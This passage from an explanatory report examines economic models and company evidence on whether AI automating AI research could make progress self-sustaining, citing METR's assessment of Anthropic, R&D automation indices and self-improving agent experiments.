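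For this to happen, each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency must add less and less to broad capabilities. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.2, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by about 15 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency always raised broad capabilities by half a per cent, broad capabilities would accelerate too. But if this effect shrank by more than 13 per cent with every doubling, growth in broad capabilities would slow even as algorithmic progress accelerated.

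A narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming. It might produce breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields moved slowly. It could broaden later if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that let AI learn efficiently from a few examples in any field.

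AI can improve faster than it affects the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. This is only weak evidence that AI's capabilities are narrow, because firms may be slow to adopt systems that could already help them.

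Faster progress in a narrow area such as programming would not by itself produce superintelligence, but it could still pose serious risks, because a system with superhuman programming skills might also be superhuman at breaking into computers.

### Tasks that only people can do

The simple calculation of a tenfold limit assumes that the human share of the work stays fixed, but AI keeps taking over more tasks. Tadepalli asks whether it can do this fast enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. He is dissatisfied with models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In those models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

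In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, there is plenty of AI labour for some tasks, but people still have to do the others, which limits progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them.

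Tadepalli then compares the growth of each with the growth of research staff, as in other estimates of *r*:

- **Efficiency.** He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore brings about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of 1.
- **Capability.** METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Based on the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. For each doubling of research effort, the limit that human tasks set on research doubles about 3.45 times.

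The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that this 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the runs.

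The capability estimate is probably too optimistic because task length is a poor guide to what AI can do, as GPT-6's failures at debugging suggest. If the last human tasks are hard for reasons other than length, such as the need to judge which research direction is worth pursuing, AI may still be unable to do them even with a longer time horizon. Cunningham and a co-author compare AI research to picking apples. AI quickly picks all the apples it can reach, then contributes less until it can reach higher.

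Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments. This helps explain why σ hardly matters to his result, while Whitfill and Wu's result depends on it almost entirely. In Tadepalli's model, automation keeps shrinking the share of work that needs the scarce input, human labour. But if experiments need chips, a company can't automate that need away in the same way. It has to learn more from each experiment or get more chips.

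### Work that takes time

Some research has to happen in sequence, because researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next. In Jones's equation, which omits this limit, a large enough workforce can make progress at any speed, even if much of its work is duplicated. Philip Trammell's 2026 paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* challenges this assumption. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if parallel work is limited, models of self-improvement need another parameter, besides those for how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress feeds back into research.

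Suppose, for illustration, that no workforce, however large, could do a given piece of research more than twenty times as fast as people do it today. Suppose also that efficiency now triples every year, that β is 0.4, and that automation enlarges the workforce enough to reach this limit immediately. Efficiency would nearly quadruple in the first month, which is more than a year's progress at today's pace. But adding more AI researchers would not speed up research any further, and ideas would keep getting harder to find, so growth would slow. After a little over two years, the growth rate would be back at today's level. Efficiency would by then have risen about 1,800-fold, which would take almost seven years at today's pace.

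A limit on parallel work could therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration without preventing a very large burst. The factor of twenty is invented, and we can't estimate the real one from past data because no field has ever enlarged its workforce a thousandfold in a short time. The limit might rise as AI improved, since a system that thinks faster or chooses better experiments would finish a sequence of steps sooner.

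The example also assumes that researchers can use every improvement immediately, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If each new generation required a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year. For AI to progress ten times as fast as it does now, each generation would have to bring two and a half years' worth of today's progress.

Developers can partly avoid the wait. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could keep improving the same model after its main training, or use more efficient algorithms to train for less time. Cutting a run from three months to one on the same chips, for example, requires a threefold gain in training efficiency, which would take about seven months if efficiency doubled every 4.5 months. But a developer who uses the gain to shorten the run can't also use it to train a better model. Chan and colleagues find no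 direct evidence of how far either method could go.

### Linked software and hardware loops

A bottleneck in chips is permanent only if the supply of chips never grows. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model several technologies that improve one another. For example, better software helps design better chips, which then help develop better software.

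Two feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up its own progress by 0.7 per cent and the other's by 0.5 per cent. With hardware fixed, software has a growth exponent of 0.7, so its growth rate falls. If both improve together, the exponents add up to 1.2 and growth accelerates. For larger networks of loops, Davidson and his co-authors put these effects in a table and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself. Progress accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

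The network can also include the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already works within individual AI companies, and that it could cause an acceleration even if algorithms stopped improving.

The explosion in this model does not require every task to be automated, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. An explosion here also means growth to infinity, so the result concerns whether progress keeps accelerating, not how long that takes. If compute for experiments is the main bottleneck, AI could still accelerate its own progress, but waiting for new chips would probably make this take years instead of months.

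## What AI systems' share in AI research shows so far

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so economists no longer have to rely on equations alone to judge how strong the feedback is. The evidence concerns how much of the work AI does, how much more researchers produce with its help, and how fast AI capabilities rise as a result. An increase in one of these doesn't always lead to an increase in the next, though people often quote figures about the share of work as if they measured the pace of progress. An AI system could write nearly all of a company's code without the company getting more done, if the engineers spent the time they saved on checking that code. Researchers could also finish twice as many projects without better AI arriving any sooner, if the extra projects were unimportant.

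Most of the figures come from AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on companies' patchy, voluntary releases.

### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines added to the company's production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

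The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of that, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. The figures therefore don't measure how much human work Claude has replaced, since much of its code may be work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years, so without Claude they would probably never have been made.

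Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share in its research as a whole, through the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

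Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the term for level 4, and it somewhat overstates Claude's role because a person still chooses the task. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The large rise since February is probably real, but the exact percentage depends on how Anthropic divides and rates the work.

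OpenAI uses a different measure. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This is also the company's own measurement, and under its definition people still choose the research priorities.

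### How much more researchers produce

AI's clearest successes are on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic test. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold gain on this test does not imply the same gain in real training runs.

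Claude has also done well on the more open problem of how a weaker AI system could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each solution closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong system when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale systems.

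Research without a ready-made score is harder for AI systems. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. Two cases are not many, and the authors may have favoured their own approaches, but few people were better qualified to judge the work. However, Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop.

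Anthropic tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the next step badly. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. This second copy preferred the answer of the best model from November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

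Staff surveys suggest much larger gains in output, but they are weak evidence. When Anthropic surveyed 130 research employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, employees reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

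People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but this does not make self-reports more accurate. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Even accurate self-reports would only describe individual output. If every engineer wrote code 12 times as fast, Anthropic would still have to review the code and run the experiments, and it says that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

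### Systems that rewrite their own code

A few experiments have tested self-improvement directly. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a programming agent that edits its own code. The agent is a language model plus a program that gives it instructions and tools, such as a way to edit files. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own program, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive.

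After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, and from about 14 to 31 per cent on a second test, which covered several programming languages. The improved agents were better at programming, the skill they needed to improve themselves, so this was recursive self-improvement.

However, the language model never changed, so the agent could only learn to use the model's fixed abilities better. Newer models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench.

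AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, sped up the training of the kind of model it runs on. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time by 1 per cent.

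AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Such gains soon level off, because the calculation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, and making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. DeepMind called AlphaEvolve's gains moderate and said that each round of feedback took months.

### Whether capabilities are rising faster

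None of this shows whether AI is improving faster than before. That requires a measure that stays comparable over many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale, on which newer models keep scoring higher even after they have mastered the older tests. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and later estimated that it had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The 2024 speed-up coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, and it came too early for AI research assistants to explain much of it.

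METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI can do, have also grown quickly, from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. But METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what its tasks can measure. Time horizons have therefore become an unreliable way to detect further acceleration.

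The best evidence on the pace of AI research comes from a single company. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). From August to October, a small team from METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

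On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers this estimate very uncertain.

METR's conclusion is compatible with the Risk Report because the two make different comparisons. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace. AI would account for 80 per cent of that increase, or about 0.7, so the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace. Research would then be about 1.6 times as fast as without AI, which is less than twice.

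Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated recent pace of AI progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two doubts that METR itself raised. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

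A single jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. If an index normally rises 15 points a year, an extra jump of 13.5 points makes one year look 1.9 times as fast, even if growth then returns to normal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models fit this pattern, with one jump at Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump because they continued the faster trend. METR saw test scores for three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. This evidence makes a single jump less likely, but three models in a few months are too few to establish a new long-term pace.

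Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

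METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mostly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of the work. The pace has therefore doubled before full automation.

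### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to work out whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. They follow the feedback once round the loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI, then to more productive research, and back to better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

1. **The returns to research effort, *r*.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they take this to be 1.
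2. **The research gained from more capable AI.** This is the percentage by which research productivity rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. **The capability gained from better algorithms.** Each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so each doubling adds about 4.5.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. To reach 1, each point must make research roughly 15 per cent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

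To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made researchers four times as productive by then, as Anthropic's staff said in the March survey, each point would have added about 9 per cent, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The strength of the loop would then be 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

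One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which makes research about 1.5 times as productive. But when *r* is 1, research effort has to double to produce the next doubling in the same time. AI supplies only part of that increase, so progress would slow if the company stopped adding people and chips.

All three numbers are uncertain, and fairly small changes to them can move the result across the threshold:

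| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 0.3 |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 0.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |

The last row uses Anson Ho's estimate, which covers all stages of training. That estimate would put the loop above the threshold only if research effort, including the work AI does, has kept tripling each year. This is doubtful now that companies run so many AI agents.

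The 9 per cent is the weakest number, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. It relies on what employees said about their own work, and labour is only one input to research. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and test scores, so it assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute. That assumption may be wrong if many algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

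Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that does not need surveys. Earlier research implies that one extra point on the index has about the same effect as 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. The effect on research as a whole then depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Even with the higher figure, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI for one extra point to raise its research productivity by 15 per cent.

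No company publishes this share, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1 per cent or less at the start. Cunningham and colleagues expect the research gained from each percentage point to keep rising too, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but could soon become so. Chan and colleagues also think the newest systems are likely approaching the threshold.

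METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled does not show that the company has crossed that threshold. If growth in staff and chips alone would produce one unit of progress, a loop strength of 0.6 adds another 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If staff and chips keep growing at the same rate, progress will eventually settle at 2.5 times the pace it would have had without the feedback. A loop strength of 0.5 would be enough for a doubling.

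With a loop strength above 1, the first doubling of the pace could look the same, but progress would then keep accelerating. The threshold requires a gain of 15 per cent per point, which would make researchers roughly ten times as productive over the 16 points in the calculation. Anthropic's staff may already feel that productive, since they reported a twelvefold gain in October. But METR considers such polls very weak evidence, and the newer model presumably scores higher on the index, which would spread the gain over more points. The evidence would be stronger if the pace kept rising while the company's staff and chips grew no faster than before.
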